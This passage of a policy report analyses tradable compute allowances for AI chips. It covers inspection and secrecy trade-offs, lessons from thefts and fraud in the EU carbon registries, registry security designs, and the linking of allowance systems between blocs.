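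Making the host responsible is the easiest rule to check, and it also covers customers from states outside the agreement. Making the owner responsible would involve far fewer companies, since most users rent from a few providers, but a provider could put its chips in a subsidiary in a country with spare allowances. Making the user responsible best matches what governments fear about their rivals, but it requires the most information.

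If customers in state B rent chips in state A and transfer allowances to A, inspectors have to match three figures for each rental: the allowances that left B's account, the allowances that arrived in A's account, and the chip-hours used in A's data centre. A state could limit its own firms' use of compute abroad by restricting how many allowances they transfer.

### Keeping secrets

A government may refuse to let inspectors see what its military computes, and a company won't want competitors to learn who its customers are or when it is training its next model. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

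Location checks need not reveal much. They are often only precise enough to identify the country a chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could work out their own position and prove only that they are in a permitted area. This would need new hardware, and replacing most of the world's chips would take more than a year. Military data centres may also have no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the American bill of that name partly because companies could use on-site audits for such places.

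Workloads are harder to keep secret from an inspector who has to check them. The trusted data centre in the Oxford plan would analyse the records and return only the result, so neither side would see the other's code or data. Building it would take time, because both sides would first have to be satisfied that its machines and software could not secretly leak information or fake results.

A cruder method would work sooner. A state could declare some sites closed to log inspection and surrender allowances as if every chip there ran at full speed all year. If a military site's 10,000 chips ran at half speed, the state would surrender twice the allowances its actual computing required. Inspectors would still have to count the chips. Because the method wouldn't show what the chips were used for, it suits a cap on total compute better than one on training.

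### How ready are the tools?

Avellar and Grunewald rate several tools by how established they are and how hard they would be to evade. The ratings are their own judgments, not test results.

| Tool | What it helps to prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who should have them | Feasible for new chips, hard for those already sold |
| On-site inspection | That the real chips are present | Established, hard to evade |
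| Timed location check | Roughly where a running chip is | New, hard to evade |
| Short-notice return | That a chip is still in the country | New, hard to evade |
| Audit of usage records | How much each customer used | New, moderately hard to evade |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether the declared work accounts for the activity | Needs hardware that both sides trust |
| Limits built into the chip | That use stops when the allowances run out | Needs research and new chips |

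The readiness assessments of the registry, power and network monitoring, and built-in limits come from other studies. CSET is less enthusiastic than Avellar and Grunewald about having owners send in chips and considers remote location checks more robust.

Limits built into the chip would be the neatest way to enforce an allowance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list tamper-proof FLOP limits and digital licences among the tools for pausing dangerous training. With such licences, a lease could be a code that lets 10,000 chips perform a set amount of computing and then expires. The chips would need a reliable counter, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the most technically ambitious kind of monitoring. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes putting part of this enforcement in hardware, because ordinary location checks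 only report that a chip is in the wrong place, and someone must then act on the report.

Chips that someone can switch off remotely also create a problem of trust. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. American lawmakers are wary as well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the Chip Security Act as saying that nothing in the act should be read as requiring a "kill switch". A state would probably accept automatic limits only if it could inspect the design and if no rival could change the limits alone.

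### The cost of constant trade

Inspectors can verify a fixed quota with only occasional counts, because any large increase in a state's chips is a violation. When states trade quotas, the permitted number keeps changing, so inspectors have to check each state's chips against the latest records.

Suppose ten states have 100,000 chips each. If they can't trade, inspectors could visit each state once a year and test 300 chips, or 3,000 in all. Now suppose companies in those states sell chips to one another 1,000 times a year, with the allowances attached. If inspectors test 60 chips when each shipment arrives, they make another 60,000 tests a year. Smaller shipments would hardly reduce the testing per sale, since a sale of 1,000 chips needs almost as large a sample as one of 10,000.

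Rentals add to the registry's work. If each state's data centres serve 500 foreign customers on month-long contracts, the registry has to match 60,000 rentals a year with usage records. If 1 percent of the records contain an error, inspectors will have about 600 discrepancies a year to explain, or about a dozen a week. Most would be typing mistakes or late reports, but a few might be the first sign of a secret training run.

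Slow reporting would make the search harder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report usage twice a year. If the firm from B rented its chips in January and the cloud company reported it in July, the firm would have finished its model five months earlier. A treaty that allowed monthly rentals would probably need daily or weekly records, at least for large customers.

Transfer records could also match perfectly yet omit chips that nobody declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors in the 1980s relied heavily on visits to known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The more staff an authority assigned to reconciling transfers, the fewer it might have to look for hidden data centres.

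### Trading rules that are easier to check

The treaty could allow trade only in holding allowances. Inspectors would then have to verify chip sales, but not who rented the chips or for what. A firm from B could still rent 10,000 chips in A, so the agreement would limit the number of chips in each country but not how much compute its companies could use. That may be acceptable if the main fear is breakout, because A could cut off foreign customers in a crisis.

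Minimum lease terms would reduce the number of records. If every foreign rental had to last a year, the 60,000 monthly records in the example would become 5,000. A firm that needed chips for only one month would have to pay for twelve or find others to share the contract. Sharing would bring back short rentals unless the rules banned it. Small firms with occasional projects would suffer most.

Fixed trading windows would help even more with sales. Suppose companies could agree on prices at any time, but chips could cross borders only four times a year. If A owed B 500 chips and B owed C 500, A could send them straight to C. Among ten states, nine shipments are always enough to settle everyone's balance, so there would be at most 36 a year instead of 1,000. At 60 tests per shipment, that is about 2,200 tests a year. Any chip that crossed a border between windows would be suspicious. The saving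 depends on the chips being interchangeable, though, and a buyer who wanted a newer model wouldn't accept a different one. Firms would also wait up to three months for delivery.

Another option is to allow trade only between inspected sites. Inspectors would already have verified the chips at both ends, and cameras and seals could record each departure and arrival. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes machines that regularly confirm they are still together, which would help show that nobody had removed one between inspections. Closed military sites couldn't trade, and poorer states might be unable to afford the equipment. An international fund could pay for it, perhaps from a small fee on each transfer.

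A first agreement could combine several of these rules. States could sell holding allowances only a few times a year, move chips only between inspected sites, and hold each state responsible for every chip on its territory. This would give up some of the gains from trade, but inspectors could check most of the rules with tools that exist now or are close to ready. Trade in use allowances could start later, once inspectors can measure what rented chips do without seeing their users' secrets.

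## How were carbon allowances stolen, and what would protect a compute registry?

Inspectors can count every chip correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if someone has altered the registry they check the count against. The European carbon market had similar problems between 2008 and 2011, when tax fraudsters, hackers and one government each exploited a different weakness in its records.

Before 2012 every EU country kept its own registry. Forest Trends' *Carbon Crooks Arrested in Romania?* (2011) describes 27 registries built by 27 separate development teams. An allowance existed only as a numbered entry in one of these registries, and anyone could hold allowances, even without owning a factory. When someone requested a transfer, the national registry sent the request to two central logs, where it was checked against the Kyoto Protocol's rules and the EU's. These checks made allowances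 nearly impossible to forge, but they couldn't establish whether the person requesting the transfer was the owner. One Czech broker compared allowances to bearer bonds, which belong to whoever is holding them.

### Stealing the tax

The most expensive crime was theft of the value-added tax (VAT) on allowances, rather than of the allowances themselves. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 allowances from another EU country at €15 each, free of VAT. He sells them at home for €15 each plus 20 percent VAT, collects €300,000 in tax and disappears. His customer reclaims the €300,000 from the tax office, which never received it. The customer can then sell the allowances abroad, and another trader can bring them back in and repeat the scheme, so police call it carousel fraud. Allowances suited it because they needed no lorries or warehouses.

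Several trading platforms noticed an unprecedented rise in volume in late 2008, and trading peaked in May 2009. Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months, and that fraud made up as much as 90 percent of the market in some countries. At the €3 per allowance in the example, a €5 billion loss would take almost 1.7 billion sales, many of them presumably resales of the same allowances.

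Governments responded one at a time, and the fraud moved from country to country. It began in France and spread to the Netherlands and Britain, then to Germany and Italy, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How major banks turned a blind eye to the theft of billions* (2019). BlueNext, the Paris exchange where much of the trading took place, closed on 8 and 9 June 2009 while France set the VAT rate on allowances to zero, which left no VAT to steal. EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions* reports that the Netherlands, Britain and Spain had also changed their rules by December. During 2010, police raided several hundred offices and arrested more than 100 people (Europol, 2010).

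The fraud did not affect the cap on emissions, since every allowance was genuine and the registries recorded each sale correctly. Compute allowances would be open to the same fraud if governments taxed domestic sales and exempted cross-border ones, so governments would need to agree on the tax treatment before trading began. They should also be wary of treating heavy trading as a sign that a market is working.

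### Stealing the allowances

The thefts began in early 2010, when criminals used phishing to trick people into giving away their passwords. The attackers are thought to have targeted 17 registries, and account holders in Germany lost about 250,000 allowances, according to CMCC's *Hacker attacks the European Union's carbon registries*. Larger thefts followed within a year.

| Date | Victim | Allowances taken |
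|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | Holders in the German registry | About 250,000 |
| 16 November 2010 | Holcim's Romanian cement company | 1.6 million |
| 10 January 2011 | Austrian government | 488,000 |
| 18 January 2011 | Halyps, a Greek cement company | 300,000 |
| 18 January 2011 | Holders in the Czech registry | 1.3 million |

The January figures come from *Victim of stolen carbon credits* by the law firm HFW, which counted 3.1 million stolen allowances worth €45 million. That total includes a million stolen from Holcim, a theft that HFW dates to January but court records place in November. Without Holcim's allowances, the total is about 2.1 million, close to the Commission's estimate of up to two million. Forest Trends reported more than two million stolen from the Czech registry alone, possibly because early reports attributed several countries' losses to it.

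The Czech theft is the best documented. Shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday 18 January, someone phoned in a bomb threat to the Prague building that housed OTE, the state-owned company running the registry. By around midday, the thieves had moved the allowances out and sold them. At about eight the next morning, Blackstone Global Ventures, a Czech firm, found its account emptied of some 450,000 allowances worth €7 million. OTE had to search its books by hand for the serial numbers of the stolen allowances, and didn't have them until the end of the day. By then the allowances had passed through Estonia and possibly Poland, Germany and Liechtenstein.

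That same week, OTE had been due to install a security system that would have sent a second password to each trader's phone. Fourteen of the 27 registries had not made such upgrades, which a Commission spokeswoman said would have cost less than $10,000 per country. Better security in the other thirteen protected their traders less than they might have expected, because an allowance stolen in Prague was just as valid in Germany.

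### Selling credits twice

The third case may not have been a crime. European companies could meet part of their obligations with credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. A company surrendered the credit to its government, which could count it towards the country's Kyoto target. Hungary already had more than enough allowances to meet its target, so in March 2010 it sold 793,000 surrendered credits to a Hungarian company for roughly €9 each. The contract at first forbade reusing them in the EU market.

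Within days the credits had passed through three more companies, and Deutsche Bank had bought 492,000 of them at an average of €11.66. The bank sued the last seller, and *Deutsche Bank AG v Total Global Steel Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2012) recounts the chain. Deutsche Bank's own Budapest branch had recommended that the Hungarian government sell such credits, though the bank withdrew in late 2009. On 8 March the seller's director mentioned on the phone that someone had offered him "surrendered" credits, but neither he nor the bank's saleswoman understood what that meant. They agreed the first deal two days later. When the news broke, BlueNext suspended spot trading (trading for immediate delivery) from 17 to 22 March.

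Since 18 December 2009 the Commission had used the central log to reject any credit that a company tried to surrender a second time. Without that check, one tonne saved in India or China could have covered two tonnes emitted in Europe. But the log still allowed used credits to change hands, so a buyer could pay full price for a credit that no European company could use. The Commission stopped most of those transfers on 19 April. A compute registry could avoid the problem by cancelling each allowance as soon as its holder surrenders it, so that no government has used allowances to sell.

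### What the EU changed

The day after the Czech theft, the European Commission suspended transactions in every registry, except for issuing and surrendering allowances. Its *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011) said the suspension would last at least a week. The first five countries, including Germany, France and Britain, reopened their registries on 4 February, after persuading the Commission that they met a minimum standard of security (European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011)). The suspension did limited damage because companies didn't have to surrender allowances until the end of April.

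The EU then moved the accounts into a single Union Registry. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* (2013), transfers outside a trading platform must be confirmed through a separate channel, such as a phone, and normally approved by a second person. Transfers can start only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on working days and take 26 hours, according to OTE's *Overview when transactions are initiated and completed*. If these rules had applied to the Czech theft, a transfer confirmed at 11 a.m. on Tuesday would have gone through at 1 p.m. on Wednesday. Blackstone found the theft at 8 a.m. that day, so it would have had about five hours to get the transfer cancelled.

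Account holders can avoid the delay by keeping a list of trusted accounts. Factories and power stations can normally send allowances only to accounts on their list, and adding an account takes a second person's approval and four working days (Swedish Energy Agency's *Trusted accounts*). A thief with one stolen password can therefore no longer send the allowances to himself. Registry administrators also had to tell each other whom they had refused an account, so that a person turned away in one country couldn't simply apply in another. Later, EU lawmakers brought allowances under the rules for financial instruments, which put more of the trading under supervision.

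According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015), a summary of its report on the market's integrity, reported incidents fell markedly, but the auditors still wanted tighter checks on new accounts and better monitoring of transactions. No EU body supervised the whole market, and some private spot deals and smaller traders remained a problem despite the financial rules. The auditors also warned that the market "remains at risk to VAT fraud", EUobserver reported. Their 2020 report on the scheme was about free allowances. In 2023 the European Commission acknowledged that a rule on reporting private transfers had not been applied consistently, so monitoring was still incomplete eight years after the audit.

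### Who owns a stolen allowance?

The thief has usually vanished by the time a case reaches court, so either the original owner or a later buyer bears the loss. The first English case to reach trial concerned 21,000 allowances that a fraudster took from Armstrong, a German company, in January 2010 after obtaining its password. He sold them to Winnington, a British trading firm, which resold them almost at once for a small profit.

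The judge decided that allowances were property and that the thief had held them on trust for Armstrong, according to Clifford Chance's *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012). Winnington had to pay because it knew the seller might have no right to the allowances and deliberately did not ask the questions an honest buyer would have asked (LCCSA's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012)). A more careful buyer might well have won. The owner's chances also depended partly on where the thief sold the allowances, because German law gave buyers very strong protection. Even there, a lawyer told ICIS Heren, a judge could make a buyer who had acted with malicious intent return them.

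EU rules now tend to favour the buyer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) gives title to an allowance to the person whose account holds it. Once a transfer is final, nobody can reverse it except as the registry's rules allow. According to the 2013 rules, which Lexploria reproduces in a later judgment, the victim of a theft may still sue for compensation, but the law should protect someone who bought in good faith. Without this protection, buyers would have to investigate the history of every allowance, and few would trade with strangers.

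Eight days after the theft, Holcim asked the Commission to freeze the stolen allowances before anyone could use them. The Commission replied that it had no power to block individual allowances, and that transaction records were confidential for five years. The EU's anti-fraud office did send data to Romanian prosecutors, but only in April 2011. Holcim sued for damages and lost. In *Holcim (Romania) v Commission* (2016), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed that the Commission could suspend a whole registry in an emergency but couldn't freeze particular allowances. By then ScottishPower and International Power had surrendered some of the stolen allowances and said they had bought them in good faith, according to *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*.

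Each stolen allowance still covered only one tonne of emissions, whoever used it, so the thefts did not harm the climate and the EU could treat them as disputes about money.

### When the thief is a government

The EU's solution would work much less well between rival states, because they care most about who uses the compute. A government could steal allowances, sell them to a front company and have its own developer buy them in apparent good faith. Hungary's used credits passed through four companies in about a week without anyone trying to hide where they came from.

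Reversing the transfer would often be useless. Suppose state A steals use allowances for 7.2 million chip-hours from state C, enough to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, and trains a model before C notices. If the authority replaces C's allowances and C uses them, total computing will exceed the cap by 7.2 million chip-hours. Deducting the same amount from A's next quota would eventually offset the excess, but A would still have the model. Theft of holding allowances is easier to remedy because the authority can order A to switch off chips that it still owns, although it can't recover what they have already computed.

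This is a reason to make newly transferred allowances unusable for a while. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before chips move, so a 14-day wait for the matching allowances wouldn't delay a chip sale. The wait would inconvenience a firm that wanted to rent chips the next day. A treaty could allow faster transfers between trusted accounts in the same country and keep the full wait for cross-border transfers.

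The authority would also need the power to freeze particular allowances within hours, which the Commission lacked. A state could abuse this power by falsely reporting a theft whenever a rival bought compute. A freeze might therefore lapse after ten days unless a panel from several countries extended it, and a state that made false reports could lose some of its own quota. Suspending the whole registry would be a poor substitute, because an attacker could halt a competitor's purchases by breaking into any account and prompting the authority to close the market.

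A government might want a false registry entry only to make a military build-up look legal. Suppose A has 100,000 chips and the same number of holding allowances, and secretly buys another 10,000 chips. If its officials type 10,000 more allowances into the national registry, inspectors who compare the chips with that registry will find that they match. A central log would expose this, because the world total of allowances would be 10,000 too high. But if someone used a stolen password to move 10,000 allowances from C's account to A's, the total would still be correct and the log would not reveal the theft.

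The owner of stolen allowances would have to notice the theft, which might take months. The thefts from the Czech registry happened in January, when companies had little reason to check their balances because they didn't have to surrender allowances until spring. Under quotas based on population, a similarly vulnerable owner would be a country with millions of spare allowances, few data centres and a small registry office. The authority could notify owners of every transfer through a separate channel and require each state to confirm its balance once a month. Poorer states would probably need help paying for this, and richer states would have good reason to provide it.

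Requiring a second person's approval is also weaker protection when governments keep the accounts. It works in a company because a dishonest trader has to recruit a colleague. In a state registry, both officials may answer to the same minister, so the second approval should come from outside the country.

### One registry or many?

Linked national registries would be easier to negotiate, since each government would keep its own records. But each additional registry would give thieves another place to break in. If each of 27 registries had a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 42 percent. The thief could then sell the stolen allowances anywhere in the system, as the hackers who broke into the Czech registry did. Each government would also administer records that its rivals relied on.

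A single international registry would have one standard of security and could trace a stolen allowance without asking several offices to search their records. But an intelligence agency that broke in could alter any balance in the world, and it would spend far more on the attempt than carbon thieves would. Neither the United States nor China would accept a registry on the other's servers, and a neutral host would have to withstand both countries' spies.

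A third design would keep identical copies of one log, at least one in each major state and one with the authority. Firms would still deal with a national office, but a transfer across a border would count only after the seller's government, the buyer's government and the authority had each signed it with a separate cryptographic key. The holders would compare their copies daily. If an official changed the American copy, it would no longer match the Chinese one, and the holders would see this by the next day. A thief would need keys from two rival governments. Chip counts would still be necessary, because two governments could agree to record a sale that never took place.

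The governments that rely on the copies would also have to be able to read them. Holcim couldn't find out who had received its allowances, and a state in that position would assume its rival had taken them. The registry could let each state trace allowances it once held through every later account, but the state would then see some of its customers' trades. Firms would dislike that, and the states buying the allowances might too.

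Requiring three signatures also has drawbacks. Each government could block its own firms' foreign trades by declining to sign, and the authority could delay anyone's. A deadline for the authority would limit ordinary delays, but its silence would have to count as refusal, because otherwise an attacker could knock its computers offline and wait for the deadline to pass. Some honest sales would therefore fail whenever the system broke down.

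## Could separate compute allowance systems be joined?

Governments might cap compute one country or bloc at a time. Those with allowance systems could then link them, so that a firm in one system could surrender allowances issued by another. The EU and Britain agreed in November 2026 to link their carbon markets in this way. Earlier attempts elsewhere have had mixed results.

### How two prices become one

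Suppose two carbon markets, North and South, each issue 100 million allowances a year, each covering one tonne of emissions. An allowance costs €80 in North, where emissions are expensive to cut, and €40 in South. In both markets, the price falls by €1 for every extra million tonnes that firms may emit and rises by €1 for every million fewer.

Under a full (two-way) link, northern firms buy southern allowances until the price is €60 everywhere, by which time 20 million have moved. North avoids cuts that would have cost an average of €70 a tonne, and South makes cuts costing €50, so the link saves €400 million a year. If both governments auction all their allowances, the yearly gains and losses are:

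| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls from €80 to €60 | Rises from €40 to €60 |
| Emissions (million tonnes) | Rise from 100 to 120 | Fall from 100 to 80 |
| Firms | Gain €2.2 billion | Lose €1.8 billion |
| Treasury | Loses €2 billion | Gains €2 billion |
| Country as a whole | Gains €0.2 billion | Gains €0.2 billion |

The transfers within each country are about ten times the country's net gain. If the governments give allowances away instead, a northern firm with spare allowances gets €20 less for each one, and a southern firm that is short pays €20 more.

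A country as a whole can also lose from a link. Flachsland, Marschinski and Edenhofer (2009) write in *To link or not to link* that this can happen because of existing market distortions or changes in the prices at which a country trades. Britain has a market distortion because its fossil-fuel power stations pay a carbon tax of £18 a tonne on top of the allowance price. Allowances cost about £60 in Britain and €82 (roughly £68) in the EU, according to *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026). Emitting an extra tonne is therefore worth £78 to a British power station and £68 to an EU firm, but a link would draw allowances towards the EU, where their price is higher. The British government has signalled that the tax will end in April 2028, three months after the planned start of the link.

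Under a one-way link, only one system accepts the other's allowances. If North accepts southern allowances, the result is the same as with a full link, because allowances would only flow north anyway. If only South accepts foreign allowances, no trade takes place, because no southern firm wants to pay €80 for a northern allowance. *Linking Tradable Permit Systems* (Jaffe, Ranson and Stavins, 2009) concludes that a one-way link stops the price in the accepting system from rising above the price in the other.

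Governments can also limit trade in allowances. If North admits only 5 million southern allowances, prices settle at €75 in North and €45 in South, and the firms allowed to import them make €150 million on the difference. The first trades are the most valuable, so a quarter of the unrestricted trade still brings 44 percent of the saving. North could instead set an exchange rate, requiring five southern allowances for every four tonnes emitted. Trade would then stop when prices reached about €68 in North and €55 in South. North would emit 11.7 million tonnes more and South 14.6 million less, so total emissions would fall by nearly 3 million tonnes.

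Two systems can be linked without agreeing to it if both trade with a third. SteelOrbis' *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027* (2026) reports that an indirect link can qualify a country for exemption from Britain's planned tax on carbon-intensive imports, as Switzerland's link through the EU would.

### What each government gives up

If the caps are fixed and the records are accurate, linking the systems doesn't change the total number of allowances. North and South still issue 200 million between them. Linking is risky if the rules let one side issue more allowances or check less, because the effects spread to the other.

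Suppose South has promised to sell unlimited extra allowances at €50. Before the link, nobody wants them because the market price is €40. After the link, northern firms buy southern allowances until the price is €50 in both systems. North then emits 130 million tonnes and South 90 million, so South has to issue 20 million extra allowances. The link has given North a price ceiling it did not adopt. Jaffe and colleagues note that such measures spread in both directions under a two-way link, but only to the accepting system under a one-way link.

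Linking also strengthens the incentive to loosen a cap. If South issues one million extra allowances while the systems are separate, its price drops by €1 and its auction revenue falls by about €61 million. If the systems are joined, the price drops by only 50 cents, and South earns €9.5 million more while North loses €50 million. This is a version of the incentive that Helm found for states choosing their own quotas.

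Joining two systems also spreads the effects of weak enforcement. If southern inspectors catch one cheat in four and the fine is €200 per missing allowance, the expected fine is €50 per missing allowance. That deters cheating when an allowance costs €40, but not when it costs €60. Southern firms that hide emissions can also sell the allowances they avoid surrendering, and northern firms will use them lawfully.

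### Five attempts to link carbon markets

| Systems | Preparation | Link began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Quebec | Joint planning from 2008 | January 2014 | Still linked |
| Ontario with those two | Agreement in September 2017 | January 2018 | Ontario left within months |
| EU and Australia | Announced August 2012 | Planned for July 2015 | Australia repealed its scheme in July 2014 |
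| EU and Switzerland | Talks from 2011, treaty signed in 2017 | January 2020 | Still linked |
| EU and Britain | Decision to link in May 2025 | Planned for January 2028 | Agreed but not ratified |

California and Quebec designed their carbon markets together before linking them, with the same kind of price floor and eventually joint auctions. Quebec was still affected by California's politics. In May 2016, a lawsuit and doubts about the future of California's programme had put buyers off, and a joint auction sold only about a tenth of the current allowances on offer, which reduced the Quebec government's revenue.

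Ontario left far more abruptly. Doug Ford won the provincial election in June 2018 after promising to scrap carbon trading, and his government cancelled the scheme in early July. The linking agreement only asked members to try to give a year's notice. California and Quebec had already blocked transfers from Ontario accounts on 15 June to stop companies rushing to sell in their markets. They calculated that about 13 million more allowances had left Ontario than entered it. They let the companies that had bought those allowances use them, and withdrew the same number of their own to protect the joint cap.

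Holders inside Ontario did worse. The province had raised nearly C$3 billion from its auctions but expected to pay about C$5 million in compensation. Koch, an American trading company, had bought about $30 million of allowances in the May auction and received no compensation. It brought a claim against Canada under the North American free-trade agreement. It lost in 2024 because the tribunal found that the allowances weren't a protected investment. A foreign buyer might have had a better chance in an English court, given the ruling in the Armstrong case that allowances are property.

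Australia's planned link with the European carbon market never began. It would first have let Australian firms meet up to half of their obligations with European allowances, and from 2018 it would have let European firms use Australian ones. Australia agreed to drop its planned price floor and limit its use of Kyoto credits. Then Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish carbon pricing, and he abolished it the next year. The Swiss link took effect nine years after talks began, and Switzerland had to bring aviation into its scheme.

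### Britain and the EU

Joining the British and European carbon markets has been slow, although it should have been easy. Britain belonged to the European market until the end of 2020, and the scheme it started in January 2021 largely copied the EU's, according to Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency. The negotiations took 18 months, and the link won't start before 2028. The first deadline that firms can meet with allowances from either system is 30 September 2028.

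British and EU negotiators had to match the rules of their emissions trading schemes in several areas. Before the talks, the research group UK in a Changing Europe (2025) expected disagreements over which sectors to include and how closely Britain would have to follow EU law. Britain will charge ships for half the emissions of their international voyages, as the EU does. It will also abolish its minimum auction price. Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) quotes the government as saying that a price floor in only part of a linked market would be impractical.

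Mint's *EU Close to Deal to Link UK Carbon Market After Brexit Split*, citing people who knew the draft, reports that a separate formula will limit Britain's cap from 2031 to 7.1 percent of the number of allowances the EU issues. If the EU issues 1,000 million, Britain can issue up to 71 million. This removes most of the temptation to issue extra allowances. Britain will also create its own market stability reserve, starting with at least 29.5 million allowances.

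Britain's price will move more because its market is much smaller. At the November prices, and assuming that firms in both systems respond to price in the same proportion, the joint price would be about €81. British firms would pay roughly €9 more per tonne, and EU firms would save less than €1. In return, Britain expects its exporters to avoid the EU's carbon border levy. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026) values the exports concerned at £6.5 billion and gives the government's own estimate that the deal could add up to £3.8 billion a year to the economy by 2040.

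Britain gives up a good deal of control. It must update its rules as EU law changes, and it may help shape new EU rules but won't vote on them. Under the negotiating terms described by ICAP, a network of governments with carbon markets, arbitrators would settle disputes, but the EU's Court of Justice would make the final rulings on EU law. Peers (2026), in *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*, notes that this role for the court partly reverses the original Brexit settlement. The treaty texts had not been published when he wrote in late November.

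As of December 2026, both sides still have to ratify the deal. Mint reports that it can take effect only a month after the final notifications for separate agreements on food standards and youth mobility, though the two sides may apply it provisionally. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, wants to abolish the carbon levies, so Britain could still withdraw, as Ontario did.

### Paris accounting as a lighter link

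Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries trade emission cuts without accepting each other's allowances. When one country sells a cut to another, the seller adds the tonnes back to its reported emissions and the buyer subtracts them, which is called a corresponding adjustment.

Suppose two countries each have an emissions target of 100 tonnes. The seller emits 90 and sells a cut of 5 tonnes to the buyer, which emits 105. After the adjustment, the seller reports 95 and the buyer 100, for a total of 195, which matches their actual emissions. Without the seller's adjustment, the reports would total 190, because both countries would have counted the same 5-tonne cut.

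Letting each government keep its own rules and prices and approve each type of trade separately requires less integration than linking. However, it does not ensure strict limits. Countries set their own targets, so one with an easy target can sell reductions without making any extra cuts, much as Russia and Ukraine could under the Kyoto Protocol.

Trade has been slow to develop. Governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2016, adopted the main trading rules in 2021 and completed them in 2024. The first transfer towards a national target took place around the start of 2024, when Switzerland received 1,916 tonnes of emission reductions from an electric bus programme in Bangkok. In 2025 it received about 12,000 tonnes from cleaner cooking stoves in Ghana. Both amounts are tiny compared with the tens of millions of tonnes Switzerland hoped to buy by 2030. Swiss campaign groups also argued that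 Bangkok would have got electric buses anyway, a problem that corresponding adjustments don't address. Larger volumes have gone to airlines, which have their own offsetting scheme. In 2024 Guyana authorised more than 7 million forest credits for them.

### An American system and a Chinese one

No government or researcher is known to have proposed linking compute allowance systems, but efforts to link carbon markets suggest that one difficulty would be delay. Britain and the EU plan to link their carbon markets more than two and a half years after deciding to do so. If software became three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would allow nearly 18 times as much capability by the end of such a delay.

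Each bloc would shrink its cap, probably at a different speed. If the American cap fell to 333 after a year and the Chinese cap to 500, a full link would give them 833 allowances to share. With equal demand, American developers would use about 417, a quarter more than their government intended. Britain solved this problem by tying its cap to the EU's, but Washington and Beijing would each want the other to be the one that adjusts.

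A single exchange rate could not join two systems that measure compute differently, because the ratio between the measures depends on the chip, unlike the ratio between tonnes and American short tons. Suppose the American bloc counts rated speed, so that an H20 needs about a sixth of an allowance, and the Chinese bloc counts inference speed, so that the same chip needs 1.2. An H100 needs one allowance in both. One Chinese allowance is then worth one American allowance for an H100 but only about a seventh of one for an H20. If allowances traded one to one, companies would register each chip in the bloc that required fewer allowances for it, so H20s would go to the American bloc. The blocs would have to agree on a common unit before they traded, which is much of the work of creating a single system.

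Secrecy would be a harder problem. In a linked system, an American firm might buy an allowance that a Chinese company claimed to have freed by switching off a chip. If inspectors couldn't enter the data centre, the chip might still be running, and the company would have been paid for a false claim. The Chinese government would have the same worry about American sites. Dividing the value of an allowance by a safety factor would help only if someone knew how much cheating to expect.

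A limit on net flows is more useful because it also limits the damage from cheating. If no more than 20 allowances could cross between the blocs in a year, and one bloc secretly issued 500 false ones, at most 20 could reach the other that year. The blocs would still get a good part of the gain from trade, since the first few trades are worth the most. But any net flow strengthens one rival relative to the other, so governments that wouldn't sell part of their compute limit directly would have little reason to do it through a link. A limit on net flows seems better suited to a link between allies, or between a bloc and a neutral country with weaker inspections.

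A linking treaty would also need rules for when a government leaves. A notice period helps buyers plan, but it also gives holders time to move allowances out of the departing system before those allowances lose their value. The treaty could freeze transfers between the blocs on the day a government gave notice and keep both caps in force until the notice expired. Allowances already sold to the other bloc are harder to deal with. If the remaining bloc followed the example of California and Quebec, it would honour them and withdraw the same number of its own, leaving its other firms with less compute. If it cancelled them instead, buyers would demand a discount on every foreign allowance from the start. Leasing allowances for short periods rather than selling them would keep the number affected small.

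The two blocs could also recognise each other's audits without trading anything. Each would keep its own cap and allowances but accept the other's chip counts if the inspectors followed an agreed procedure. A cloud company with data centres in both blocs would then need only one inspection method. Airlines flying between Britain and the EU are due to get a similar simplification, with a single office handling both carbon schemes. The blocs could also make corresponding adjustments for rented chips. If a Chinese firm rented 50 chips in the American bloc, the American report would subtract 50 and the Chinese report would add 50. Neither side would have to accept the other's allowances.

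Two governments could accept each other's compute audits without letting firms trade allowances across the border. This wouldn't move compute to the firms that value it most, so it would bring none of the gains from trade. It would also require some access to each other's sites, which either government might refuse. But a false audit would mislead the other government without giving anyone an extra allowance, and either government could stop accepting the reports at any time without leaving developers with worthless foreign allowances.
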